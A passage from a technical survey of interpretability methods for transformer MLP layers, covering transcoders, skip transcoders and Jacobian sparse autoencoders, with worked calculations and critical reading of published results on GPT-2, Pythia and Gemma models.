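That is small compared with the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream (Shabalin and Piotrowski). With 50 active features, the transcoder's Jacobian has rank at most 50, so there are at least 2,254 independent directions in which a small change to the input leaves the output unchanged. The real layer has 9,216 gated neurons, nearly all of which contribute, and its Jacobian can have the full rank of 2,304.

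How much the transcoder loses by this depends on how unevenly the layer responds to different directions. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. The best alignment a rank-k matrix can reach with a given Jacobian is √(Sₖ/S), where S is the sum of the Jacobian's squared singular values and Sₖ is the sum of the k largest squares. If all 2,304 singular values were equal, the best alignment for k = 50 would be √(50/2304), or about 0.15. If the 50 largest squares made up 90% of the total, it would be about 0.95. The bound therefore does not prove that transcoders are poor models of the layer. Establishing the size of the mismatch requires measuring real Jacobians, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did when they compared features with neurons.

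The simplest layers are the hardest for a transcoder to reproduce sparsely. Suppose the layer just halves its input, y = x/2. A ReLU feature can respond to only one side of a direction, so the transcoder needs two features per direction, one for positive values and one for negative values. Half of these features are active on a typical input, so in Gemma 2 2B the transcoder would need 2,304 active features to represent this linear function. A transcoder limited to 50 active features has to leave out most of the map, which is one reason to add a skip connection, a separate linear path from input to output.

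Training does little to prevent such omissions, because the loss compares only outputs on real text, where inputs are spread very unevenly across directions. As with the memorised point in the first section, a transcoder can fit these inputs well and still respond wrongly to small changes in them.

### How well transcoders preserve the model's predictions

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 Small (120 million parameters by their count) and on the 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models. For each model they varied λ to get substitutes of different sparsity, then measured each substitute's L0 and the model's next-token loss with it in place. At a given L0, the loss with transcoders was as low as with SAEs or lower on all three models. They caution that they could not search training settings thoroughly, so better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the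 transcoders. They call this result "faithfulness", but they measured how well the transcoders replace the layer, not their mechanistic faithfulness.

*Gemma Scope* (2024), which accompanied a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, found the opposite. On Gemma 2 2B, transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs trained on the MLP outputs at the same L0. The paper considers that transcoders may not carry over well to larger models or modern architectures, and that JumpReLU may help SAEs more than transcoders. The architecture is a plausible cause, since all three models that Dunefsky and colleagues used have plain MLP layers, while Gemma 2's are gated. A gated neuron's output can grow with the square of its input, while a ReLU feature's output grows linearly, so a transcoder may need several features to approximate one neuron over its range.

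The two results conflict less than they seem to about which tool to use. An SAE on the MLP output receives the vector it has to reconstruct, while a transcoder has to compute that vector from the MLP input, so one would expect the transcoder to be somewhat less accurate at equal sparsity. The SAE's advantage doesn't help with tracing connections, since an SAE on the output leaves the nonlinear layer in place. The Gemma 2 finding does mean that a transcoder's more readable connections may make it less accurate, and that results from GPT-2 and Pythia are a weak guide to how much accuracy is lost in newer models.

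Ge and colleagues report results for replacing each MLP layer of GPT-2 Small on its own. Their loss score is 100% if the replacement leaves the model's loss unchanged and 0% if it raises the loss as much as ablating the layer's output does. The table shows a selection of their results, with variance explained converted to FVU.

| MLP layer | L0 | FVU | Loss score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.6 | 0.06 | 99.7% |
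| 1 | 48.6 | 0.18 | 86.4% |
| 2 | 50.9 | 0.14 | 81.2% |
| 6 | 90.3 | 0.27 | 82.9% |
| 10 | 94.9 | 0.20 | 81.6% |
| 11 | 79.1 | 0.20 | 77.3% |

With 20 features, the transcoder captures the first layer almost fully, possibly because the layer's input still depends mostly on the current token, which leaves less to compute. From layer 3 to layer 9, the transcoders use more features but miss roughly a quarter of the variance. Layer 2 has about half the FVU of layer 6 and a slightly lower loss score. The loss scores are only loosely comparable, however, because ablation does more damage in some layers than in others.

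### Whether people can read the features

In the blind study from the first section, Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random transcoder features with the 50 SAE features and judged each from the text that activated it. The results were:

| | Interpretable | Possibly | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 41 | 8 | 1 |
| SAE on MLP inputs | 38 | 8 | 4 |

The difference between one and four uninterpretable features could easily be chance in samples this small. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good dictionaries would show a gap at least that wide about a third of the time. The study supports the modest conclusion that transcoder features are about as readable as SAE features. It also tests features only by their activating text, which shows what the encoder responds to but not what the feature writes to the residual stream. A feature with a clear label for its input may not have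 one for its output.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested the connections in a case study on GPT-2 Small. They chose a feature in layer 8 and tried to work out what it responds to without reading any of the text that activates it. They used only the weights and the circuits computed on prompts whose words they kept hidden. By following the strongest connections back to features in the first layer, which they could identify from the tokens whose embeddings activate them, they concluded that the feature responds to semicolons in parenthetical academic citations. When they then read the text, they found that they were right. A guess this specific would be very hard to reach if the connections were mostly noise. But the case study covers only one feature, and a feature with such a narrow trigger is probably among the easier ones to identify.

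### The greater-than circuit

When GPT-2 Small completes a sentence like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", it puts more probability on two-digit endings above 37 than below it. Earlier researchers had traced this behaviour to certain attention heads and several late MLP layers. Dunefsky and colleagues studied layer 10, one of those MLP layers, to find which of its transcoder features are responsible for the behaviour.

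They ran the prompt with start years from across the century and ranked the features by how much their activation varied from year to year. They then computed the direct effect of the highest-ranked features on each possible ending. This effect is the feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the ending token's output vector, which replaces the later feature's encoder vector in the earlier product. The highest-ranked features respond to a range of start years and change the probabilities of the endings in a way that fits the task, for instance by promoting years later than the ones they respond to.

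To compare the transcoder's features with the layer's own neurons, they kept only the k highest-ranked of each, set the rest to zero, and measured the probability on valid years minus the probability on invalid ones. When k was small, the features preserved more of the model's preference for valid years than the same number of neurons did. The neurons must do better when all 3,072 are kept, because that restores the original layer exactly, while the complete transcoder still has approximation error.

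The comparison shows that a short list of features describes this behaviour better than an equally short list of neurons. Part of this advantage arises because the features come from a dictionary eight times as large, and because training pushed the transcoder to concentrate its output in a few of them. Only tens of features are active on any one prompt, so the top 20 can account for much of the transcoder's output, whereas 20 neurons are under 1% of the layer. The comparison also covers only one task, so it does not settle whether neurons are a bad unit of analysis in general.

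### Adding up a whole circuit

Ge and colleagues built the whole graph at once. They trained SAEs on the embeddings and attention outputs, and replaced the MLP layers with transcoders. If the attention weights are held fixed, every active feature is a linear function of the features before it. A single backward pass gives each feature's total contribution to a chosen output. The contributions of the graph's starting points (embedding features, position and the errors of the SAEs and transcoders) add up to that output.

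To extract a circuit from this graph, researchers discard the features with small contributions. They usually compute all the contributions first and discard features afterwards. Ge and colleagues discard features during the backward pass, so a feature's contribution excludes any influence that passes through features already discarded. On 20 sentences about who receives an object, similar to those used to test RelP, their method recovered more of the output than the usual one at equal circuit size.

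They then compared two orders of the names in such a sentence, one beginning "When Mary and John went" and the other "When John and Mary went", with "Mary" as the right answer in both. Previous work had treated the two as the same task. The same attention heads take part in both, but the features differ, which a circuit made only of attention heads would not have revealed. When Mary comes second, a feature marks her as the name that follows "and", and the last token attends to the name with that mark. When Mary comes first, the model relies on a feature for a person or object that is likely to be the main topic.

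These readings rest on contributions, which are computed without intervening in the model. The paper regards this as an advantage, since models often compensate when a component is deleted, which can make an important part look unimportant. But the sum of contributions includes only features that were active in the original run, so it omits any feature that would switch on if the one suppressing it were removed. In the bracket circuit, the closing-bracket feature subtracts more than twice the final activation at one point, which suggests that suppression can be strong. The explanation of the two names is therefore a good hypothesis, which one could test by deleting the feature that marks the name after "and" and checking that this hurts the model's performance on only one of the two sentences.

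### What the linear account leaves out

Ge and colleagues describe their graph as linear without approximation, which is true of the graph because it uses transcoders in place of the MLP layers. Error terms account for the difference between the transcoders and the real layers. Ge and colleagues consider these terms uninterpretable and remove all of them before extracting a circuit. In the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, this discards about a quarter of the variance of each MLP output. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder is an approximation and that its error may contain important information. Errors may also build up when many layers are replaced at once, so later work traces circuits with explicit error terms or with cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several later layers.

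Dunefsky and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits, like Golden's maps, do not explain why a head attended to a token. Ge and colleagues handle this in a separate step. The score that sets an attention weight is a sum over pairs of features, one at each of the two positions, so one can rank the pairs and trace each feature back. Dunefsky and colleagues also note that their circuit results are a few qualitative case studies and that a systematic evaluation would be stronger.

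Normalisation weakens the split between weights and prompt. Before each MLP layer, the model divides the residual stream by a number s that measures its overall size. With this included, the contribution of feature j to feature i becomes

zⱼ (eᵢ · dⱼ) / s

Dunefsky and colleagues treat s as a constant for a given prompt. Every contribution to a given layer on a given token is divided by the same s, so s changes neither their signs nor their order. It does change their size relative to the threshold, because the bias bᵢ is not divided by s. In the example with contributions of 1.2 and 0.8 and a bias of −1.5, the later feature is active when s = 1. When s = 2, the contributions are 0.6 and 0.4, adding the bias gives −0.5, and the feature is off, although both earlier features are as active as before.

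Removing a feature also changes s. If the feature's vector accounts for 10% of the residual stream's squared length and is perpendicular to the rest of the stream, removing it shrinks s by about 5%, and every other contribution grows by about 5%. This change is usually tolerable for a single feature, but less so when an experiment removes many at once.

Some newer architectures, such as Gemma 3, also normalise the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream. Shabalin and Piotrowski explain that the encoder and decoder vectors can be compared properly only after correcting for the weights of this step. They also found that, at a similar L0, transcoders disturb the predictions of Gemma 3 more than those of Llama and Qwen models, and they connect this with the extra normalisation.

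## Skip transcoders: a substitute with a separate linear path

A plain transcoder needs 2,304 active features to halve its input in Gemma 2 2B, although a single matrix would do it exactly. Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose proposed a remedy in 2025. Their skip transcoder keeps the sparse features and adds a matrix that runs directly from input to output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

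W₁ and W₂ are the encoder and decoder. W_skip is a square matrix as wide as the residual stream, and it acts on every token. For the layer that halves its input, W_skip only has to multiply by 1/2, and no feature needs to be active.

The motive was the limit on rank, since the linear map that a ReLU MLP applies in each region of its input space has a relatively high rank, which k active features cannot reach. With the skip connection the Jacobian becomes

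J(x) = W_skip + Σ_{i∈A} dᵢeᵢᵀ

where A is again the set of active features. W_skip can have full rank, so the sum can too. But W_skip is the same for every input, so it can only supply what the layer's many linear maps have in common. The features must supply the rest, and their part still has rank k at most. A skip transcoder therefore suits a layer that amounts to one fixed linear map plus a few corrections that depend on the input. If the layer's linear maps have little in common, the skip connection helps much less.

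Training starts with W₂ and W_skip at zero and b₂ at the average MLP output. The untrained skip transcoder therefore returns this average for every input, which gives an FVU of 1.

### What the linear path improved

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose compared SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders on Pythia 160M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, with k set to 32, 64 or 128. Transcoder features were easier to interpret than SAE features. Adding the skip connection lowered the reconstruction error and left the interpretability scores roughly unchanged. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, reach the same conclusion about a skip transcoder for the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. It has 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token, and they trained it on 8 billion tokens. The skip matrix adds only about 1% to its parameters, so extra capacity probably doesn't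 explain the lower error. Comparing at equal k still somewhat favours the skip transcoder, because k doesn't count the dense contribution of W_skip.

Even with the linear path, the substitute raised the model's loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on only 25% of the data when Paulo and Belrose ran it in place of this one layer. The 25% figure is rough because the loss on their test prompts did not fall steadily from one checkpoint to the next.

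The interpretability scores come from an automated pipeline. A language model generates a one-sentence explanation of a feature from text that activates it. Another instance of the model then uses the explanation to predict whether the feature is active on new text. In the variant called detection scoring, Paulo and Belrose used 100 texts that activated the feature and 100 that did not.

In a much harder test, they also removed the transcoder's encoder and had Llama 3 8B predict every feature's activation from its explanation. The model's loss was then about as high as if the MLP output had been set to zero. The main cause was false positives. On average, the predictions were correct for about 80% of inactive features. Even 99% would have been too low, because 1% of 32,768 features is about 330, ten times the number that should be active. Detection scoring hides this problem, since half of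 its examples are active. Equal detection scores therefore show that features from plain and skip transcoders are about equally easy to recognise, but not that the explanations are precise enough to reproduce the features' behaviour.

The scores also cover only the features. If the skip connection takes over part of the output, that part drops out of the test.

### The linear share of a single neuron

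The more linear an MLP layer is, the more a fixed linear map can contribute, and one can calculate how linear a single neuron is. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives the best linear and quadratic approximations of an MLP layer with Gaussian inputs. The linear case uses Stein's lemma, which implies that the best-fitting line has the neuron's average slope.

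Take a ReLU neuron whose input z is a standard normal variable. Its slope is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the best line has slope 1/2. The line's intercept is the neuron's average output, 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The variances are

variance of the line = (1/2)² = 0.25

variance of ReLU(z) = 1/2 − 1/(2π) = 0.341

The line therefore explains 0.25/0.341, or 73%, of the variance. The other 27% is easy to identify if we write ReLU as a sum:

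ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2

The line reproduces z/2 and replaces |z|/2 with its average. For |z| alone, the best line explains none of the variance, as with the evenly spread inputs in the first section.

Despite its 73% share, the line doesn't capture the neuron's switch between slope 0 and slope 1. At z = −2 the line gives −0.60 where the neuron gives 0, and at z = 2 it gives 1.40 where the neuron gives 2. The line's slope is 0.5, which is wrong at every input. Someone who read connections from this line would wrongly conclude that the neuron responds equally strongly to changes in z at every input.

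The share also depends heavily on how often the neuron is active. The same formulas, with the average of z shifted and its standard deviation kept at 1, give:

| Average of z | How often the neuron is active | Variance explained by the best line |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 9% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 99.5% |

A linear map is worst at reproducing neurons that respond to something rare, and these are likely to interest interpretability researchers most.

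Gated neurons are even less linear under comparable assumptions. A plain GELU neuron with standard normal input is 72% linear. For the gated neuron GELU(g)·u, with g and u independent standard normal variables, the best linear map explains only 19%. Independence is an idealisation, but it is plausible because Shabalin and Piotrowski report that a neuron's two input vectors are approximately orthogonal. The linear share rises if the mean of u is well away from zero.

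The shares of single neurons don't determine the share of a layer. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are each 73% linear, but their sum is |x|, which has no linear part, and their difference is x, which is entirely linear. For a whole plain layer with Gaussian inputs, the best linear map is

W₂ diag(average of φ′(z)) W₁

This is the average of the layer's Jacobian over all inputs, so it omits whatever cancels out. One has to measure how much remains in a real layer.

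### Whole blocks and the residual stream

The best-known measurement of how linear transformer blocks are comes from Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They fitted the best linear map from the residual stream before a block to the residual stream after it, and scored the fit from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect fit. Models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families scored around 0.99.

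That figure is weak evidence about how linear MLP layers are, because each block adds its output to its input, and the input alone predicts most of the sum. Suppose a block adds a vector one tenth as long as its input, and no linear map can predict any of that vector. The squared length of the unpredictable part is then only 1% of the total, and the score is still 0.99. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the blocks' outputs are small and that linearity drops significantly when the input is subtracted. Their blocks also include attention, so the score does not measure MLP layers alone.

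Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, subtracted the input before fitting. In Mistral 7B, which has gated MLP layers, the fraction of the block's output that a linear map explained rose steadily with depth, from 0.17 in the first block to 0.58 in the middle and 0.93 in the last. In GPT-2 it was about 0.95 in every block. The figures for Mistral are probably too high. Salfati fitted each map on 8,192 tokens and apparently measured the fit on the same tokens. With 4,096 input dimensions, the map has one coefficient per output dimension for every two tokens, so it can fit a good deal of noise. The formula also divides the error by the output's total size instead of its variance, so a constant part of the output can count as linear.

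Salfati also ran the linear maps inside the model and measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better), which does not depend on the fit statistic. Replacing Mistral's last block with its linear map raised perplexity by 1.71 on held-out text. Deleting only that block's MLP layer raised it by 3.05, so the linear map preserves something the model uses. When Salfati replaced five blocks one after another, the fit fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151. Each replacement changes the inputs to later blocks, and a linear map that was accurate on the old inputs need not be accurate on the new ones. A trained W_skip could have the same weakness, because it is also fitted to inputs from the original model.

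### MLP layers on their own

In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) fitted a linear map to each MLP layer of BERT, an older language model, without the residual stream. They used almost 900,000 tokens, which is ample for BERT's 768 dimensions. The map left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, so by this measure BERT's MLP layers are about half linear.

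Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, asked how much the missing part matters for prediction. Balogh fitted a linear map to one MLP layer at a time, ran the model with the map in place of the layer, and measured the rise in perplexity on held-out text. The cheapest and most expensive layers among those tested were:

| Model | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
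| GPT-2 Large | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513.2% |

Replacing a model's middle layers mostly did little harm to its performance, and the layers where replacement did the most harm tended to be near the beginning or end. Replacement harmed the two GPT-2 models far less than the Pythia models, so the linear share depends on the architecture and training as well as on the activation function. The fits used only 10,000 tokens, which is few for the 2,560 dimensions of Pythia-2.8B, and overfitting may have made replacement look more harmful there.

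Balogh concludes that most MLP computation is nearly linear. The table supports a weaker claim, because replacing a layer with a linear map can also do little damage when the layer hardly matters for the prediction. Explained variance has the opposite weakness, since a linear map could explain most of an MLP layer's variance and still miss what later layers need. Salfati found a similar problem in GPT-2's residual stream, where eight directions carried about 95% of the variance in the middle blocks, but keeping only those eight raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

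The increase in loss also varied widely across tokens. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map raised the loss on the median token by only 0.003, but on 5% of tokens it raised it by 0.45 or more. This is encouraging for skip transcoders, since a fixed linear map could handle most tokens and a few features could handle the exceptions. Those features would have to respond to context, not just to the token itself. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the nonlinear layer in one sample of Wikipedia, and their loss increases in a second sample were almost uncorrelated with those in the first (r = 0.04). TopK is not ideal for this pattern, because it activates k features on every token, even when the linear map would be enough.

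BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia all have plain MLP layers. The calculation for a single gated neuron suggests that the linear share could be considerably smaller in gated layers. Salfati's figures for Mistral don't show whether this is true, because they combine the MLP layer with attention.

### Adding quadratic terms

If a straight line is not enough, one can add squares and products of the inputs. For the ReLU neuron with standard normal input, the best quadratic is approximately

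ReLU(z) ≈ 0.20 + 0.50z + 0.20z²

The best quadratic for ReLU explains 97% of the variance, compared with 73% for the best line. For |z|, the best quadratic explains 88% and the best line explains none. Quadratics suit gated layers especially well, because a gated layer without its activation function is exactly quadratic. But a quadratic, like a line, doesn't stay at zero for negative inputs. At z = −3 it gives about 0.5 where ReLU gives 0, and the error grows as z falls further.

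Belrose and Rigg tested their approximations on a small ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits. The quadratic version explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The linear version fitted well early in training but quickly became less accurate, which they interpret as the network learning linear features before quadratic ones. The original network also depends on the linear version's main directions. Removing four of them from the images cut the network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to nearly chance, although people could still read the digits.

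They left transformers to future work, and the size of the quadratic is a serious obstacle there. In Gemma 2 2B, a full quadratic has about 2.7 million coefficients for each of the layer's 2,304 outputs, or 6 billion for one layer, more than the number of parameters in the whole model. The inputs to a transformer's MLP layer may also be far from Gaussian. A skip transcoder is a more compact compromise that keeps only the linear term and leaves the rest to sparse features.

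### The cost of a dense matrix

In Gemma 2 2B, W_skip has 5.3 million entries and contributes on every token. Paulo and Belrose leave analysing it to future work, and nobody seems to have published an interpretation of a trained skip matrix since.

Google DeepMind (2025) still included skip transcoders in Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* justifies the linear path with the idea that MLP layers behave partly linearly. The developers found the skip connection consistently beneficial and recommend it for tracing circuits.

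A circuit can include the linear path without any approximation. Suppose one MLP layer lies between an earlier feature j and a later feature i, and a skip transcoder replaces it. Leaving normalisation aside, the contribution of j to i that passes through no other feature is

zⱼ (eᵢ · dⱼ + eᵢ · W_skip dⱼ)

Both products depend only on the weights, so the connection is still input-invariant. With n such layers in between, a route can go through W_skip or around it at each layer, so there are 2ⁿ routes. A backward pass sums them exactly, but the total doesn't show the intermediate steps. If some W_skip turned the direction for a city into the direction for its country, the graph would connect a city feature directly to a later country feature, with no node for the step in between.

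The alternative is to treat W_skip x as one node per token without decomposing it further. The graph then shows how much of the output came through the linear path, but that part remains as unexplained as an error term.

Another difficulty is that the division between features and skip matrix is not unique. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), we can rewrite any ReLU feature with encoder e, decoder d and bias b:

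d ReLU(e·x + b) = d(e·x + b) + d ReLU(−e·x − b)

The first term on the right is linear, apart from a constant, and can move into W_skip. The second is a feature that is active exactly when the original is not. If the original is active on 90% of tokens, the reversed one is active on only 10%, which makes it the better fit when k is small. A feature for ordinary prose could turn into a feature for computer code plus a permanent term in W_skip. The outputs would be identical, but someone who read only the features would misunderstand what the layer does. One could look for such cases by checking W_skip for components close to the products dᵢeᵢᵀ.

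The lower reconstruction error may not improve the model's predictions much either. For Shabalin and Piotrowski's pruned neurons, a learned skip connection from the layer's input was one of the terms that improved FVU but not KL divergence. Their substitute already had a trained linear map on its output, so the result may not apply to transcoders.

Even so, an unread skip matrix can be preferable to a plain transcoder's error term, because W_skip is one fixed matrix that someone can study, while the error can differ on every prompt. The skip connection therefore helps when it replaces error but hurts when it replaces output that readable features would have supplied. Lower error at equal k, with unchanged scores, could reflect a mixture of both. Measuring how much of the output the features supply, with and without the skip connection, would help separate the two effects.

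## Jacobian sparse autoencoders: few connections between input and output features

Transcoders and skip transcoders put a trained network in the place of the MLP layer. The Jacobian sparse autoencoder (JSAE), which Farnik and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, keeps the original layer. It trains the features on both sides of the layer so that each output feature depends on few input features. The map between them is the layer's own derivative, as in local linearisation, so there is no substitute that could memorise its data. (Jacobian matching, in which a substitute learns to copy the layer's slopes, has a different aim.)

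### How the choice of features makes a map sparse

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ − x₂

If the features are simply the coordinates, each output depends on both inputs, which makes four connections of size 1. Now describe the input with the features (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, whose activations are s₁ and s₂. The same layer becomes

y₁ = √2 s₁

y₂ = √2 s₂

Only two connections remain. The sum of their absolute values falls from 4 to 2√2, about 2.83, while the sum of their squares stays at 4. An L1 penalty on the connections therefore favours the second description, although the layer has not changed.

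For any single matrix, the singular value decomposition finds perpendicular input and output directions such that each input direction connects to at most one output direction. So a sparse Jacobian on one token would reveal nothing about the layer. The JSAE's task is harder because the same features have to give sparse connections on every token, and a few of them still have to add up to each activation vector.

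### The paired SAEs and the loss

A JSAE is a pair of TopK SAEs, one on the layer's input x and one on its output y. Farnik and colleagues define a function from the activations of the input features to those of the output features:

f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ d_x ∘ τ_k

The steps run from right to left. τ_k keeps the k largest input features, and the input SAE's decoder d_x turns them into an input vector. The original MLP layer f computes its output from that vector, and the output SAE's encoder e_y, which includes its own TopK step, converts the output into features.

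Training minimises

MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |∂f_s,ᵢ/∂sⱼ|

where MSE is the mean squared error, x̂ and ŷ are the two reconstructions, and sⱼ is the activation of input feature j. With λ = 0 this is the loss of two ordinary SAEs trained independently. The last term is the L1 penalty on the Jacobian of f_s. Dividing by k² makes it an average over the entries that can differ from zero.

The decoder vectors are rescaled to length 1 after every training step. Otherwise, shorter decoder vectors with larger activations would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. Transcoder training has a similar loophole, but there the decoder vectors would grow and the activations would shrink.

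Farnik and colleagues first passed the input SAE's reconstruction x̂ through the MLP layer and trained the output SAE on the result. Training was unstable because every change in the input SAE changed the output SAE's training data, which were meaningless at the start. They then passed the real x through the layer instead, so both SAEs learn from the model's own activations.

### From a trillion entries to 1,024

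With dictionaries of 32,000 features, a training batch of 1,000 tokens would need a trillion Jacobian entries. TopK makes this manageable because, at k = 32, only the 1,024 connections between active features can be nonzero on a given token, about a millionth of the full matrix.

An inactive output feature stays at zero when the input changes slightly, so its derivative is zero. Inactive input features need the extra step τ_k. Raising one slightly above zero would otherwise change the decoded vector and therefore the layer's output. Because the raised feature is still not among the k largest, τ_k sets it back to zero, so the derivative with respect to it is also zero. The step doesn't change the values of f_s, because the input SAE has already kept only k features.

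For the plain MLP layer, whose Jacobian we have already derived, the remaining k × k block is

J_active = E_y W₂ diag(φ′(z)) W₁ D_x

The rows of E_y are the encoder vectors of the active output features, and the columns of D_x are the decoder vectors of the active input features. Each entry of the resulting matrix is the connection eᵢᵀJdⱼ from local linearisation. The formula needs only three matrix multiplications and a few elementwise operations, whereas automatic differentiation would need k backward passes.

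Farnik and colleagues timed ten runs of each method on Pythia-70M, using 100 million tokens and one RTX 3090 graphics card. A JSAE pair took 72 minutes on average, and one ordinary SAE took 33. Two ordinary SAEs would therefore take 66 minutes, so the Jacobian term adds about 9%.

### Sparsity and what it costs

The main experiments use layer 15 of Pythia-410M, with 300 million training tokens, k = 32 and dictionaries 64 times as wide as the residual stream. Entries of the Jacobian between active features are almost never exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues counted how many exceed a small threshold, such as 0.01, in absolute value. JSAEs had far fewer entries above the threshold than ordinary SAEs in this layer, in layer 3 of Pythia-70M and in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

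The coefficient λ sets the trade-off between sparse connections and good reconstruction. On Pythia-410M, λ = 0.5 gave a much sparser Jacobian with only a slightly worse score for preserving the model's predictions. On Pythia-70M the best value was about 1, and larger values made all the quality measures worse. The score is an average over the two SAEs, so it understates the decline for the output SAE, where almost all of it occurs.

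Farnik and colleagues don't explain this asymmetry. One possible cause is that the penalty involves the output SAE's encoder but only the input SAE's decoder, whose vectors have a fixed length. Shrinking all the output encoder vectors and biases by 10% lowers the penalty by 10%, but it also makes the output features 10% too weak, which worsens the reconstruction of y. The input SAE can't lower the penalty by rescaling in this way. If this explanation is right, the problem resembles the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes in ordinary SAEs, and rescaling the output features after training should partly restore the reconstruction.

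A different penalty might also help. Farnik reports in a forum post about the paper, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, that the team tried about a dozen penalties and that one called SCAD seemed slightly better than L1. SCAD stops growing once an entry is large, so it shrinks strong connections less than L1 does. The team used L1 in the paper for simplicity.

A threshold count does not distinguish a sparser Jacobian from one with smaller entries overall, since halving every entry also pushes many of them below 0.01. Farnik and colleagues therefore compared norms of the Jacobian, treated as one long vector. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values, while higher norms such as L4 depend more on the largest entries. Suppose one entry is 1 and the other 1,023 are 0.05. If every entry halves, every norm halves. If only the small entries fall, to 0.01, the L1 norm drops by 78%, from 52.2 to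 11.2, while the L4 norm drops by less than 0.2%. In layer 4 of Pythia-70M, the Jacobian became slightly smaller overall, but most of the change resembled the second case, so the penalty does make the Jacobian sparser.

Jacobian SAE features scored about as well on interpretability as ordinary SAE features in all the odd-numbered layers of Pythia-410M. The scores come from fuzzing, a method related to detection scoring in which a language model judges highlighted tokens instead of whole texts. The similar scores are reassuring, but they are a weak test of whether the features belong to the model's computation. Farnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary SAEs scored about as well on randomly initialised transformers as on trained ones.

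### The control with randomised weights

Because of that earlier result, the team repeated the sparsity measurements on a Pythia-410M with randomly reset weights. A method that finds learned computation should find much less of it in the random model. The Jacobians were substantially sparser in the trained model, with both JSAEs and ordinary SAEs. The penalty also increased sparsity by a much larger relative amount in the trained model.

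A commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* objected that training might have only made the layer's outputs smaller. If the trained layer were the random layer multiplied by a small constant, all the Jacobian entries would shrink and fewer would exceed the threshold, but the computation would be no sparser. The commenter suggested measures that ignore scale, such as the ratio of the L1 and L2 norms, but noted that these are imperfect too, because stretching the model's activations along one direction would make the connections to features in that direction larger relative to the rest.

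Farnik agreed with much of this. She had decided against dividing by the L2 norm because it depends too much on the many small entries, and she thought the L4 norm or the largest entry was more promising. She also said that the control was not really a central claim of the paper, but the paper's abstract in the conference proceedings presents it as evidence that models learn sparse computation during training.

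The objection seems right to me, and the norm check doesn't address it, because it only measures what the penalty does to a trained model. The scale of the entries also differs between trained models. For a typical pair of features, the average absolute entry is 0.0087 in layer 3 of Pythia-70M and 0.0007 in layer 15 of Pythia-410M, so a threshold of 0.01 is close to the typical entry in the first model and far above it in the second. The control would be much more convincing if the trained and random Jacobians were first rescaled to match.

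### What the strongest connections look like

To interpret individual connections, the team ran the Pythia-410M JSAE on 10,000 documents of web text, ranked the feature pairs by their average absolute Jacobian entry, and read the text where the top pairs had their largest entries. In the clearest case, the input and output features are both active on "didn", "isn", "couldn" and similar tokens, just before the token that completes the negative contraction.

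In the twelve examples printed for this pair, the Jacobian entry is between 0.389 and 0.399. The narrow range means little, because these are the examples with the largest entries. The activations are more informative. In one example, the input feature reaches 21.5, the output feature reaches 7.2, and the entry is 0.393. If the slope were constant down to an input of zero, the input feature would contribute 0.393 × 21.5 = 8.5, which is more than the whole output activation. In the other eleven examples, the contribution calculated this way is 12 to 25% above the output activation. So this input feature probably accounts for the output feature almost entirely, and everything else makes a small negative contribution.

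However, a large Jacobian entry does not guarantee a large contribution. In one example from another top pair, which responds to "there", the entry is 0.335, but the input feature never rises above 0.57 and the output feature reaches 4.7. The contribution is therefore at most 0.19, about 4% of the output. The pair still ranks highly because the ranking uses only the entries and ignores how active the input feature is. Multiplying each entry by the input feature's activation would give a better list.

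Farnik and colleagues print five pairs in all. The others concern German names, the prefix "non-" and food. In all five, the input and output features respond to the same kind of text. Such connections show that the layer passes a concept on, perhaps in a different direction of the residual stream. They don't show it computing one concept from several others, which is what the comparison with a Python function of five arguments led readers to expect. Farnik and colleagues call the interpretation of pairs subtle and leave it to future work. When a commenter on the forum post asked for a compelling example or a clear improvement on some interpretability measure, Farnik agreed that the paper needed one.

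### Is the map between features mostly linear?

Farnik and colleagues respond to the worry that slopes mispredict large changes by arguing that f_s is mostly linear. They took pairs of active input and output features, varied the input feature while holding all the others fixed, and recorded the output feature. They varied the input feature from 0 to 5, or to 1 above its actual value if that was higher. The median activation is 2.5, so this range covers most values that occur in practice.

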